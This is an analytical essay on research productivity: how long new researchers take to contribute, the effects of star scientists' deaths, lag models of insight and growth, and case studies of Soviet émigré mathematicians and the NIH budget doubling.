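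The fall was largest for coauthors whose topics were most similar to the star's, which suggests that they had been getting ideas from the star. The loss of the star's labor doesn't fully explain the fall, since coauthors had last published with the star an average of nine years before the death, and recent collaborators didn't lose significantly more than others. Losing a powerful friend doesn't seem to explain it either, since the fall was no larger when the star had sat on a panel that awarded grants.

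This is good evidence for the experience view, especially because the loss was greater for coauthors earlier in their careers and disappeared among those more than 25 years past their degree. But the study covered faculty members rather than students, and they were on average 24 years past their degree. Its stars were also exceptional, so it can't show what an ordinary experienced researcher contributes to other people's work.

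*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is a larger study that looked at whole fields instead of coauthors. It examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while active, some suddenly and some after long illnesses. For each paper from a scientist's laboratory in the last five years of the scientist's life, an algorithm found the articles with the most similar titles, abstracts and keywords. The study treated each group of similar articles as a small subfield, with about 76 articles on average by the time of the death. It then compared these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists had lived.

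After a star scientist died, their collaborators' papers in the subfield fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Both figures exclude the star's own papers. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the subfield's papers, so the smaller percentage rise among everyone else made up for their decline. Total output rose by about 5%, which is too small to distinguish confidently from no change.

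The new papers were also disproportionately important. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. The new papers addressed central questions in the subfield but drew on work from outside it and on more recent ideas. Papers that cited nothing from within the subfield accounted for the growth.

These results are compatible with those of *Superstar Extinction* because they concern different people. A star can give coauthors valuable ideas while discouraging other scientists from entering the subfield. When the star dies, the coauthors lose that source of ideas and the other scientists have less reason to stay away. The 20.7% fall for collaborators covers only their papers on the star's own topics, whereas the 5–8% fall covers all their work, so some of them may have moved to other subjects.

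The stars don't seem to have kept people out deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a prominent figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the more highly cited stars died, but by only 4% after the others died, an increase that could easily be chance. A star's collaborators may have continued to protect the subfield, since there was no rise where relatively many of a highly cited star's collaborators sat on grant panels. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because subfields with well-connected collaborators may differ in other ways.

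### Novices or experienced outsiders

The people who moved in were mostly not young researchers, so this does not prove that young researchers have better ideas than their elders. Azoulay and colleagues describe them as outsiders to the subfield and "not necessarily novice scientists". Across all the subfields, only 1.24% of the articles came from scientists publishing for the first time, while around half came from authors who had published elsewhere but never in that subfield.

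The study may undercount novices. It could identify authors only if they held posts in American medical schools or received federal health grants, so it missed students who never obtained such a post. When it identified several authors of an article, it classified the article by the one who had published most in the subfield, so a paper by a new student and an experienced outsider would count as the outsider's work. Still, most of these papers involved somebody experienced, and the study doesn't show that novices could have written them alone.

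The distinction between career age and field age matters for the delay. The outsiders had typically published for years but had a field age of zero, and their output in the subfield began to increase soon after the star's death. By the fifth year, this increase offset the fall in collaborators' papers. Experienced researchers can evidently produce important work within a few years in a subfield that is new to them.

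This seems to conflict with the pivot penalty, the loss of impact that researchers suffer when they move far from their earlier work. But these subfields were tiny, so a biologist who was new to studying how yeast forms spores may have come from closely related work. The outsiders also chose when to enter, presumably when they had a method or idea that suited the problem. A field that doubled its hiring would also recruit people without one.

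The outsiders published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would otherwise have done elsewhere. The subfield gained, but we don't know what their old subfields lost. A funder who cares about one problem might accept that, but it isn't evidence that recruiting outsiders speeds up research as a whole.

### Staying with a topic through a paradigm shift

Established researchers may miss ideas because they have invested in old ones. Bao and Li studied machine-learning researchers before and after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals in an image-recognition contest. Researchers who kept to their old topics fell in the citation rankings after 2012. Before then, staying with a topic had made no clear difference to their rank.

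Bao and Li call this a persistence paradox because the researchers who kept their direction published more papers than those who changed it. Those who had been most productive were also the least likely to change. The researchers who were falling behind would therefore have looked like the successful ones if judged by paper counts.

However, some of what researchers already knew was still useful. Citation ranks improved most for those whose new papers overlapped with their earlier work by 25–50%, not for those who abandoned it entirely. Persistence by itself also explained less than 1% of the variation in citation rank. The revolution itself came from persistence, since the people behind AlexNet had continued with neural networks when most of the field considered them impractical.

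Bao and Li found that researchers whose papers ranked highly one year tended to rank lower the next. They interpret this as influence passing from successful researchers to less successful ones. But their analysis compares each researcher with their own average, and people usually fall back after an unusually good year whether or not their field is changing.

Everyone in the sample had published at a leading conference before the change, and their careers already averaged more than ten years. So the study shows that established researchers could lose some of their advantage, but not that newcomers overtook them. It also found no sign that the researchers' citation rank declined as they aged, which suggests that the problem was attachment to a topic rather than age.

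Evidence about who accepts new theories is similar. Azoulay and colleagues note that direct tests have found little support for the idea behind Planck's principle, that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices. In one case that Bao and Li cite, senior geologists adopted plate tectonics faster than their juniors. The senior geologists may have had less to lose, since a professor with a permanent post can back a theory that would be risky for a student to support.

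### Less insight or a different kind

In their first year of publishing, new researchers write fewer papers than established researchers, and those papers attract fewer citations on average, so each newcomer probably produces less insight, at least during that year. Their work also seems to draw on less familiar sources and may be slightly more likely to change a field's direction, but these differences are far too small for a beginner to replace an experienced researcher.

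The evidence that newcomers bring important ideas that established researchers miss is much stronger for experienced people from neighbouring fields than for students. These outsiders contributed highly cited work to a field soon after one of its leading scientists died, and many of them could presumably have done so earlier. Part of the delay before a field benefits from new people may therefore come from capable outsiders' reluctance to enter, which longer training would not reduce. A field that grows by attracting experienced researchers with relevant methods could gain new ideas within a few years, but these studies give no reason to expect the same from an equally large intake of students.

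## Models in which output follows past headcount

In most models, a growing field's output grows as fast as its headcount even if newcomers take years to contribute. The output arrives later, but nobody can measure the lag from the field's totals while hiring continues at a steady pace. The lag affects forecasts when hiring speeds up or slows down. It changes long-run growth only in special cases, such as when a field's results determine how many people will work in it next.

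### A fixed lag under steady growth

Start with the equation from the LessWrong comment, writing *t* for the year:

*I*(*t*) = *k* × *N*(*t* − *c*)

If headcount grows at a steady rate *g*, the field had *N*(*t*) × e^(−*gc*) researchers *c* years ago, so

*I*(*t*) = *k* × e^(−*gc*) × *N*(*t*)

The product e^(−*gc*) × *N*(*t*) is the field's effective headcount, the number of fully productive researchers who would produce the same output without a lag. McAleese estimates that technical AI safety research grows by 28% a year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *g* of about 0.247. With a five-year lag, effective headcount is 29% of actual headcount at that rate, compared with 86% at 3% annual growth. The percentage is lower in the faster-growing field because a larger share of its researchers are new.

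Both fields' output still grows as fast as their headcount, since e^(−*gc*) is constant. This makes the lag impossible to detect. Suppose a field of 1,000 people has always grown at 28% a year and now produces 291 insights a year. Each researcher might produce one insight a year after a lag of five years, 0.61 after three years, or 0.29 with no lag. All three fit every year of the field's history perfectly. On a logarithmic chart, headcount and output are parallel straight lines, so moving the headcount line down (fewer insights per researcher) or to the right (a longer lag) can give the same output line.

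A forecaster who ignores the lag will therefore make no mistakes until growth changes.

### A hiring surge and a hiring stop

If output follows headcount with a five-year lag, a field that grows overnight from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 will not double its output until year 5. Until then, output per researcher is half its usual level.

If a field's headcount has been growing at 28% a year and then stops growing, its output keeps rising at 28% a year for another five years and ends up 3.4 times as high. Output per researcher also more than triples, and observers might credit the hiring stop for the gain. Output would more than triple even if 5% of researchers left each year, whatever their experience, and nobody replaced them. Headcount would fall by 23% over the five years, but the many researchers hired during the boom would still be maturing.

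These sharp steps come from assuming that everyone becomes productive on their fifth anniversary.

### Weighting people by experience

A more realistic model gives each year of experience its own weight. Let *E*(*t* − *a*) be the number of people who joined *a* years ago, *S*(*a*) the share of them who are still in the field, and *w*(*a*) their productivity relative to a core researcher's. Then

*N*(*t*) = sum over *a* of *S*(*a*) × *E*(*t* − *a*)

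*I*(*t*) = *k* × sum over *a* of *w*(*a*) × *S*(*a*) × *E*(*t* − *a*)

The fixed lag is the special case in which *w* is 0 until year *c* and 1 from then on.

In *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem*, Wu, Venkatramanan and Chiu (2015) followed 1.3 million computer science authors and found that about 53% of newcomers published nothing after their first year. About 95% of the rest continued from each year to the next, however long they had been publishing. The table applies these retention rates to fields that have always grown at 3% or 28% a year.

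| Newcomers' productivity | Who leaves | Effective headcount at 3% growth | Effective headcount at 28% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for five years, then full | Nobody | 86% of actual | 29% of actual |
| None for five years, then full | 5% every year | 67% | 23% |
| None for five years, then full | 53% after the first year, then 5% every year | 62% | 18% |
| Rises evenly over five years | 5% every year | 79% | 45% |

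The lag equation still holds if everyone is equally likely to leave. The number of people with at least five years' experience is then always 77% of the headcount five years earlier, so departures lower *k* without changing *c*. The equation no longer holds if beginners drop out at a high rate, because the yield *k*, which it treats as constant, then falls as growth rises. With the dropout rates in the third row, people in their first year make up 15% of the field at 3% growth and 41% at 28%, so a larger share of the faster-growing field is about to leave.

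Wu and colleagues' dropout rate probably overstates the problem. They point out that many of the one-year authors may be engineers or visitors from other subjects, whom a funder might never have counted as members of the field.

The shape of the learning period matters as much as its length. A newcomer who contributes nothing until year 5 loses five years' work, but one whose productivity rises evenly over those years loses the equivalent of only three. At 28% growth, the even rise makes the field's effective headcount about twice as high. Career evidence favours a gradual rise, since the most successful physicists in Sinatra and colleagues' study started at about a third of their later yearly output.

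### Newcomers and core researchers

A simpler model has only two groups, newcomers and core researchers. Suppose newcomers become core researchers at a rate of 1/*τ* a year and core researchers leave at a rate *δ*. Then

yearly change in core = newcomers / *τ* − *δ* × core

In a field growing steadily at rate *g*, the core must grow at *g* too, so the left-hand side equals *g* × core. Rearranging gives

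core / newcomers = (1/*τ*) / (*g* + *δ*)

If *τ* = 5 years and *δ* = 0.05, which matches the yearly survival rate Wu and colleagues found, a field growing at 3% has about 2.5 core researchers for every newcomer, and the core is 72% of the field. At 28% growth, there are only 0.67 core researchers for every newcomer, and the core is 40%. People train equally quickly and quit at the same rate in both fields, but the faster-growing one has a larger share of beginners.

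When some newcomers quit before joining the core, the field has to hire more people, but this ratio stays the same as long as a fifth of the newcomers present still join the core each year.

In the two-group model, if only the core produces insight, output per head is 44% lower at 28% growth than at 3%. With a fixed five-year lag, it is 66% lower. The drop is smaller in the two-group model because some people join the core almost immediately. Of the newcomers who stay, 18% join within a year, while 14% take more than ten. Most newcomers in a fast-growing field have only just arrived, so those who join the core quickly have a larger effect on output. An equivalent fixed lag can be calculated by comparing each field with one that isn't growing, where the core would be 80% of the total. This lag is 3.8 years at 3% growth but 2.8 years at 28%, so *c* varies with a field's growth rate even if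 its training never changes.

Neither version is quite right, because few people become established in their first month or after exactly five years. If we keep the two groups but count each newcomer as a third of a core researcher, output per head is only 26% lower in the faster field.

The two-group model also smooths out the hiring surge. A stable field of 1,000 has 800 core researchers. If 1,000 newcomers arrive at once and the field then stays at 2,000, the core grows to 977 after one year, 1,115 after two, 1,371 after five and eventually 1,600. Half of the eventual gain comes in under three years. A hiring stop has a smaller effect too. If a field growing at 28% then held its headcount constant, its output would rise by 70% over five years and eventually double, instead of rising 3.4-fold.

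The calculations above leave out the time that core researchers spend on training. Suppose each newcomer takes up a fifth of a core researcher's working time, or one day a week. Training then uses 8% of the core's time at 3% annual growth and 30% at 28% growth. When the field of 1,000 doubles overnight, the core's remaining research time falls 26%, from the equivalent of 760 people to 560, and takes about eleven months to recover. If each newcomer took half of a core researcher's time, core researchers in a field growing at 42% a year would have no time left for research.

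Established researchers do seem to be involved when most people enter a field. According to Wu and colleagues, the share of new computer scientists whose first-year papers had no previously published coauthor fell from 91% in 1960 to 22% in 2009. But if students save their seniors time, the net time seniors spend on training could be zero or even negative. It could also be larger than in these examples, since overstretched supervisors would increase *τ* just when the field is growing fastest.

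### The lag in Charles Jones's growth equation

The equations so far describe the flow of new insight and assume that each researcher's yield never changes. Economists usually study the stock of knowledge, and allow discoveries to become easier or harder as that stock grows. The standard equation comes from Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones, who studied inventors' ages). In the early 1990s, many growth models implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the historical record of industrial countries contradicted this, and proposed a version in which long-run growth depends on population growth.

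With *A* for the stock of knowledge and *N* for the number of researchers, the equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *N*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

where *θ* is a constant for research efficiency. The exponent *λ* allows for duplication: if it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, as people who worry about crowding would expect. If *φ* is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier, and if it is negative they make them harder. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, assumes that *φ* is less than 1 and often writes *β* for 1 − *φ*. A positive *β* means that each further percentage increase in knowledge takes more research than the last.

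To find the effect of a lag, first solve the equation without one. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of knowledge:

*g*_A = *θ* × *N*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

On a balanced growth path, where everything grows at a constant rate, *g*_A doesn't change. The top and bottom of the fraction must then grow equally fast, which means *λg* = *βg*_A, or

*g*_A = (*λ*/*β*) × *g*

The ratio *λ*/*β* therefore converts growth in researchers into growth in knowledge. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) calls it the returns to research effort and describes how to estimate it. Solving for the stock itself gives

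*A*(*t*) = (*θ*/*g*_A)^(1/*β*) × *N*(*t*)^(*λ*/*β*)

Now suppose that only people who joined at least *c* years ago contribute, and replace *N*(*t*) with *N*(*t* − *c*). Every step is the same as before. The growth rate is still (*λ*/*β*) × *g*, because headcount grew just as fast *c* years ago, and the stock is

*A*_lag(*t*) = (*θ*/*g*_A)^(1/*β*) × *N*(*t* − *c*)^(*λ*/*β*) = *A*(*t* − *c*)

Knowledge is exactly *c* years behind where it would have been and grows at the same rate. This result doesn't require steady growth. If we delay any history of headcount by *c* years, and start from the same stock of knowledge *c* years later, the whole history of knowledge happens *c* years later.

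The effect of a five-year lag depends on how fast the field advances. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010, so a five-year lag would mean two and a half fewer doublings, and chips would have less than a fifth as many transistors as they otherwise would. For the American economy as a whole, Charles Jones gives *β* as about 3 if *λ* is 1. If the number of researchers grew at 3%, knowledge would grow at about 1%, and a five-year lag would leave it only 5% lower.

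He makes a similar argument about education. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive and every researcher gets twenty years of it, the total gain in productivity is constant, so it doesn't produce continuing growth. Similarly, an apprenticeship of constant length reduces researchers' output by a constant proportion but doesn't cause a continuing slowdown.

An apprenticeship that keeps getting longer reduces growth. If it lengthens by *x* years every year, effective headcount grows at only (1 − *x*) × *g*. By Benjamin Jones's estimates, the age at which great scientists and inventors became active rose by about 0.08 years per year over the twentieth century. At that pace, 3% growth in researchers becomes about 2.8% growth in effective headcount. This small loss would last as long as training kept getting longer.

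In this equation, knowledge trails headcount even without a training delay. Suppose *λ* and *β* are both 1, so that doubling the number of researchers eventually doubles the stock of knowledge compared with its old path. The new researchers start contributing immediately, but the stock takes time to build up. If headcount grows at 3% a year both before and after the doubling, half of the eventual gain takes 23 years to arrive. At 28% a year, it takes less than three years. Someone comparing a country's productivity with its number of researchers could easily mistake this lag for a long training period.

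### When results attract or create researchers

In all of these models, headcount grows for reasons unrelated to what the field discovers. A lag can do more damage when new work depends on old work in a loop. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* gives a simple example for a field with a constant number of scientists:

d*x*/d*t* = *α* × *x*(*t* − *T*)

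Here *x* is the number of important publications and *T* is the time needed to build up a fundamental result. Publications lead to more publications, but only after *T* years. If output grows at a steady rate *s*, then *s* = *α* × e^(−*sT*). An *α* that would produce 28% yearly growth with no delay produces only 14% with a delay of five years. The growth rate is permanently halved because the delay recurs with each generation of results.

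The review then lets the number of scientists grow at a rate *n* and writes an equation for *z*, the number of publications per scientist:

d*z*/d*t* = *α* × *z*(*t* − *T*) − *n* × *z*(*t*)

If *α* is the same constant as before, the first term should also include a factor of e^(−*nT*), because there were fewer scientists *T* years ago. The same correction converts headcount to effective headcount. While *n* is constant, a smaller *α* can compensate for omitting this factor, but the equation will give the wrong answer when hiring speeds up.

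Lags can also make growth unsteady if investors respond to them. *Endogenous growth and wave-like business fluctuations* (Bambi, Gozzi and Licandro, 2014) adds a delay between innovation and its implementation to a standard growth model. In the model, research, consumption and output can keep rising and falling indefinitely, in waves about as large as medium-term movements in the American economy.

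In the most extreme case, the field's output is itself more researchers. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a version of Charles Jones's equation in which AI systems do all the research, so better systems mean a larger effective workforce. Without a delay, and with returns to research effort above 1, capability in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. They show that any fixed delay in deploying improvements, however short, prevents this. Growth still accelerates: with their illustrative value of 1.386 for returns to research effort, the logarithm of capability is multiplied by about 1.4 in every delay period. Their delay is the time before an improved system gets to work, not the time a person spends learning. In a field whose headcount grows steadily through ordinary hiring, the same delay would only make output arrive later.

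### Can a lag explain falling research productivity?

Research has become much less productive by one common measure. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers in a range of industries, products and firms, and found that this ratio had fallen sharply. For example, the industry needs more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips on schedule.

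A lag could also explain a fall in output per researcher. If new researchers take years to contribute, headcount in a field that hires rapidly will rise before output does, and output per researcher will fall even if ideas are as easy to find as ever. Suppose a field with a five-year lag has been growing at 3% a year and suddenly starts growing at 28%. For five years headcount grows at 28% a year and output at 3%, so output per researcher is multiplied by (1.03/1.28)⁵, or 0.34. It falls by 66% even though nobody's ability has changed. In the two-group model, the fall over the same five years is 40%.

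But after year 5 output also grows at 28%, so output per head stops falling and stays at its new, lower level for as long as the growth lasts. Output per head would keep falling for decades only if hiring kept accelerating or training kept getting longer.

A lag could account for little of the decline in output per researcher in the American economy. Alston and Pardey (2022) report in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that Bloom and colleagues estimated a 23-fold rise in the effective number of researchers between the 1930s and the 2000s, and a 42-fold fall in productivity growth per researcher. A 23-fold rise over seventy years is 4.6% a year. The assumption most favorable to the lag explanation is that headcount was flat before the 1930s and then began growing at that rate. In that case, a five-year lag would have reduced output per researcher once, by 20%, and even a twenty-year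 lag would have reduced it by only 59%. The actual fall was 98%. A 23-fold fall would require a seventy-year lag, which would mean that nobody hired since the 1930s had made any difference. No lag can produce the full 42-fold fall, because productivity growth slowed while the number of researchers was rising.

Steadily lengthening training doesn't help much either. If the lag grew by 0.08 years per year throughout, output per researcher would have fallen by a further 22%.

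The same is true of computer chips. If research effort was flat and then grew 18-fold at a steady rate over fifty years, effort lagged by five years still grew more than 13-fold. Chip density grew about 35% a year throughout, but if ideas had stayed equally easy to find, it should have been growing more than 13 times as fast by the end as at the start.

### What Alston and Pardey dispute

Alston and Pardey nevertheless object that Bloom and colleagues ignored lags. They are agricultural economists, and their argument concerns the time between research and its use on farms, not the training of researchers. Hundreds of studies, they write, treat productivity as depending on a stock of knowledge *K* built from past research spending *R*:

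productivity = *b*₀ × *K*^*b*₁

*K*(*t*) = *w*₀*R*(*t*) + *w*₁*R*(*t* − 1) + *w*₂*R*(*t* − 2) + …

Each weight *w* is the contribution that a year's research makes to the stock a given number of years later. The weights start at or near zero because a new crop variety takes years to breed. They rise as farmers adopt the variety, and eventually return to zero as pests evolve or something better replaces it. If research spending stays constant, the stock eventually stops growing, because new research only replaces knowledge that has become obsolete. Productivity then stops growing too, even though each dollar of research achieves as much as before.

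In this model, a country's research must grow for its productivity to grow. So if the number of researchers rises while productivity grows at a steady rate, that is not evidence that researchers have become worse at finding ideas.

This is a good objection to the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find", but it depends very little on the lag. If we removed the lag and kept the obsolescence, constant research would still lead to zero growth. Charles Jones's equation also makes long-run productivity growth proportional to the growth of research, but it does so because each percentage improvement is harder than the last, whereas Alston and Pardey get this result partly because old improvements wear out. Both sides agree that productivity growth per unit of research has declined a great deal. Alston and Pardey calculate a 38-fold fall between 1935 and 2005.

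They also offer more direct evidence from wheat. American farmers adopted about four new varieties a year in the decade after 1919 and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s, although the number of wheat-breeding scientists has fluctuated around 200 since 1970. The flow of new varieties relative to the accumulated stock of research declined until the early 1990s, held steady for a decade and then rose. Yields grew linearly over the same century, so their percentage growth slowed.

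If each new variety counts as an idea, wheat breeders have become better at producing ideas. But counting varieties has the same weakness as counting papers. Alston and Pardey answer that breeders develop many varieties to keep yields from falling as pests and the climate change, and local varieties to suit local conditions. That is a reasonable defence of the breeders, but it also means that more of their work goes into maintaining yields rather than raising them, which matters for forecasts.

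Bloom and colleagues' chart for agriculture already includes a short lag, because it compares research with productivity growth over the following five years, and it also shows the decline.

### Estimated lags between research and productivity

Estimates of the time from research to its economic effects range from a year or two to half a century. Much of the difference comes from people measuring different intervals.

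In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, Adams (1990) compared academic research with the productivity of manufacturing industries and found a lag of roughly twenty years. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) tested rival models on American agriculture and preferred one that spreads the effects of research over fifty years. Lags measured from citations are much shorter. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan found that the most common lag between universities, and between universities and firms, averages about three years. Caballero and Jaffe estimated that knowledge takes one to two years on average to diffuse.

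| Source | What it times | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Caballero and Jaffe | Diffusion of knowledge | 1 to 2 years on average |
| Adams and colleagues | Diffusion of science between universities, and between universities and firms | About 3 years |
| Adams and colleagues | Diffusion of technology between firms | 4.8 years |
| Jones and Summers, quoted by Alston and Pardey | Research investment to payoff, as a middle estimate | 6.5 years |
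| Adams | Academic technology to industrial productivity | About 10 years |
| Adams | Academic research to productivity in the industry that absorbs it | About 20 years |
| Adams | Academic science to productivity by way of other industries | About 30 years |
| Wang and colleagues | Agricultural research to farm productivity | Spread over 50 years |

None of these lags is an estimate of *c*. Each is measured from when research is done or published to when other people use the result. By the start of that period, the researchers have usually finished most of their training. A field could have a twenty-year lag between research and productivity even if every newcomer contributed an insight in the first week.

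The range also shows how much the assumed delay depends on habit. In *Slow Magic*, Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023) complain that many economists underestimate how long research takes to affect productivity and how long the effects last. Alston and Pardey cite a collection of 1,464 estimates of the returns to industrial research, 88% of which assumed no delay between the spending and its first effects. Studies of agriculture routinely allow decades. Factories may well adopt new ideas faster than farms, but probably not instantly.

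### Why the data rarely settle the lag

Researchers often assume a lag because they can't determine it from the data. If research spending grows at a perfectly constant rate, spending five years ago is a fixed multiple of spending ten years ago, so a statistical test can't show which of them caused today's productivity. Actual spending is less regular but still smooth enough to make their effects hard to separate. In a 1979 passage that Alston and Pardey quote, the economist Zvi Griliches advised researchers to assume a shape for the lag from prior knowledge and "not to expect the data to answer such fine questions".

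The work on American agriculture supports this. In an earlier version of their study, Wang, Alston and Pardey found that lag models with very different shapes gave surprisingly similar estimates of how much research raises productivity. One model looked superficially plausible even though it assumed that research has its full effect almost immediately, when breeding and adopting a new crop takes decades. The data ruled out the model that Alston and Pardey attribute to Bloom and colleagues, in which research has an immediate and permanent effect, because it implied that more knowledge lowered productivity. Long historical records can therefore rule out some extreme assumptions, but they can't determine the lag to within a few years.

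Separating the training delay from other delays is even harder. If newcomers need three years to mature and their results then need seventeen years to spread, productivity follows the headcount of twenty years ago. It would follow the same headcount if newcomers needed seventeen years and their results spread in three. Productivity figures can therefore show at most the total delay, and a funder who wants to know how soon new recruits will have ideas needs to measure the ideas themselves.

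Even then, the change in hiring has to be large. If a field's growth rises from 3% to 4% a year, output with a three-year lag differs from output with a five-year lag by only about 2%, which no measure of insight could detect. If growth jumps from 3% to 28%, output per head falls to 52% of its old level with a three-year lag and to 34% with a five-year lag. That difference might be visible even in measures as crude as counts of papers and citations.

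## What happened when fields grew quickly

A few scientific fields have had a sudden change in hiring, and others have grown so much over the decades that we can compare their early and late years. These cases can help distinguish a training delay from crowding. Both make output per researcher fall at first, but only with a delay does it recover once the recruits have matured and hiring has slowed.

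### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

In one case the newcomers were already trained, so there was no training delay to account for. For most of the twentieth century, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West. The state restricted foreign travel and publication, and officials opened letters to and from Americans. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 Soviet mathematicians moved abroad, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

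*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared American mathematicians whose earlier work resembled Soviet mathematics with those whose work did not. The study included 29,392 Americans and only 336 Soviet émigrés, but the émigrés averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, four times the American average. They were soon writing about 12% of American papers in the ten most characteristically Soviet subjects.

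They also brought ideas that Americans had missed. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times in 1990 about a problem that had stumped him and everyone he asked in America for 20 years. A Soviet visitor came from a community that had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled after 1990. Even papers from before the collapse gained readers, although English translations of many Soviet journals had been available for decades. Meeting people who understood the work seems to have mattered, as well as being able to read it.

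But the Americans who worked on the same subjects as the émigrés published less than expected. Borjas and Doran looked at the quarter of Americans with the most Soviet-like research and predicted from their earlier careers that they would publish 5,062 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published 4,015, or 21% fewer. Their highly cited papers also became about 15–20% rarer. The few Americans who wrote papers with an émigré produced about as many highly cited papers as before.

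The decline began soon after 1990 and was, if anything, larger in 2000–2008 than in the 1990s. A training delay can't explain it, because the émigrés were productive when they arrived, and Americans who only needed time to absorb Soviet methods should have recovered within a decade.

Early-career mathematicians suffered most. Among those with less than ten years' experience, people whose work overlapped perfectly with Soviet research became about three times as likely to stop publishing in any given year after 1992, relative to those with no overlap. Perfect overlap is an extreme case, so the typical effect was smaller. More experienced mathematicians showed no clear effect on this measure. An influx of established researchers can therefore reduce the number of newcomers who stay long enough to join the core.

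In the next generation, students with an émigré adviser went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but only about 3% of students had one. Students of Americans whose research resembled Soviet work published less than before, and Borjas and Doran's rough calculation suggests that the losses outweighed the gains.

### Did total output rise?

The émigrés published 371 mathematics papers a year in the United States in the 1990s, but the Americans published about 607 fewer a year than predicted. The combined total was slightly below what Borjas and Doran expected from the Americans alone, whereas on the simple headcount view it should have been 371 papers a year higher.

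This result depends on the predictions, though, and these were not very accurate. The quarter of Americans whose work least resembled Soviet mathematics published 39% more than predicted, even though the émigrés should hardly have affected them. A second method, covering 1992 to 2008, put the combined total 284 papers a year above the prediction. The margin of error includes both no gain and a gain of 433 papers a year, the émigrés' full output. The evidence that particular Americans lost out is therefore stronger than the evidence that mathematics as a whole gained nothing.

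Apart from the émigrés, both totals also leave out anyone who first published after 1989, the group competing for their first jobs when the émigrés arrived. In 1991–92, citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty posts in American mathematics, and unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12%.

The shortage of jobs probably explains much of the damage. Mathematics departments that awarded PhDs had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, so there was little room for anyone new. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, and all of them refused. When the number of posts is fixed and all are filled, a new arrival has to displace somebody, which wouldn't happen in the same way if a funder created a post for each recruit.

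Competition for journal space and readers could also have caused some of the losses, and it would have affected even countries that received no émigrés. Borjas and Doran repeated their analysis in 26 countries to see which kind of competition mattered. Losses tended to be larger where more émigrés settled and where mathematicians published more in international journals. These two factors explained about 80% of the variation among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, which is a small sample, and between 17% and 37% across all 26.

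Some countries also fit the pattern badly, so competition for local jobs can't be the whole explanation. Indian mathematicians whose research resembled Soviet work lost nearly as much output as their American counterparts, though only eight émigrés moved to India. In Israel, the number of émigrés equaled 12% of the mathematicians already there, but the estimated loss was smaller and could have been due to chance.

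This crowding differs from the kind Benson-Tilsen described in AI, where new researchers arrive with the same ideas as one another. The Soviet mathematicians knew things that Americans didn't, but they still displaced people because posts and readers' attention were scarce. If journals print a fixed number of pages, counting papers may also miss an improvement in their content. Total citations were about 4% higher than predicted, which is consistent with a small improvement or none.

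### The doubling of the American health research budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of NIH, the American health research funder, increasing it by about 15% a year. Supporters had argued that the money would draw on an "untapped reservoir of talent" and help more young scientists start their own laboratories. But according to Pacific Standard's *How We’re Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health*, ten years after the doubling ended, success rates for grant applications had fallen to historic lows, and the proportion of laboratories led by young scientists was little more than half what it had been in 1998.

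The article attributes the trouble to the failure to keep the budget growing after 2003. A simple example shows why a budget that merely stops growing can have this effect. Suppose a funder supports 100 five-year grants at a time, so that 20 end and 20 begin each year. If its budget then doubles over five years, it can start about 35 grants in the first year of the boom and 46 in the fifth, because it has new money as well as the money from grants that have ended. In the sixth year the budget stays level, and only the 35 grants from the first year of the boom end. The funder can therefore start only 35 new ones, a quarter fewer than the year before, even though its spending has not been cut.

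Meanwhile, universities that expanded during the boom have more people applying. If the number of applicants has doubled by the sixth year, each applicant's chance of success is about 13% lower than before the boom, and if it has tripled, the chance is 42% lower. We might expect newcomers to lose the most, because established scientists have track records and existing teams.

Crowding therefore seems to have followed the doubling, but a delay would have produced some of the same signs. At the current median age of about 42 for a first major NIH grant, someone who began a doctorate at 23 in 2000 would not win one until 2019. When Pacific Standard assessed the results in 2013, most of the students recruited during the boom would still have been too young to lead a laboratory, even with plenty of money available. The share of laboratories led by young scientists could also have fallen because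 older scientists were retiring later.

Grants and laboratories also don't measure insight, since people can make discoveries before they lead a laboratory. The doubling might therefore have increased insight while making careers worse. To find out, we would need to compare discoveries in the subjects that grew most with those in similar subjects that grew less, which we can't do with agency-wide success rates.

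### Attention in large fields

Even if every recruit has a job and a grant, their colleagues have limited time to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this can slow a field and suggest two possible reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers may judge new work by its connection to famous papers, which discourages authors from straying far from them. New ideas may also compete so intensely for attention that none gets enough to spread through the field.

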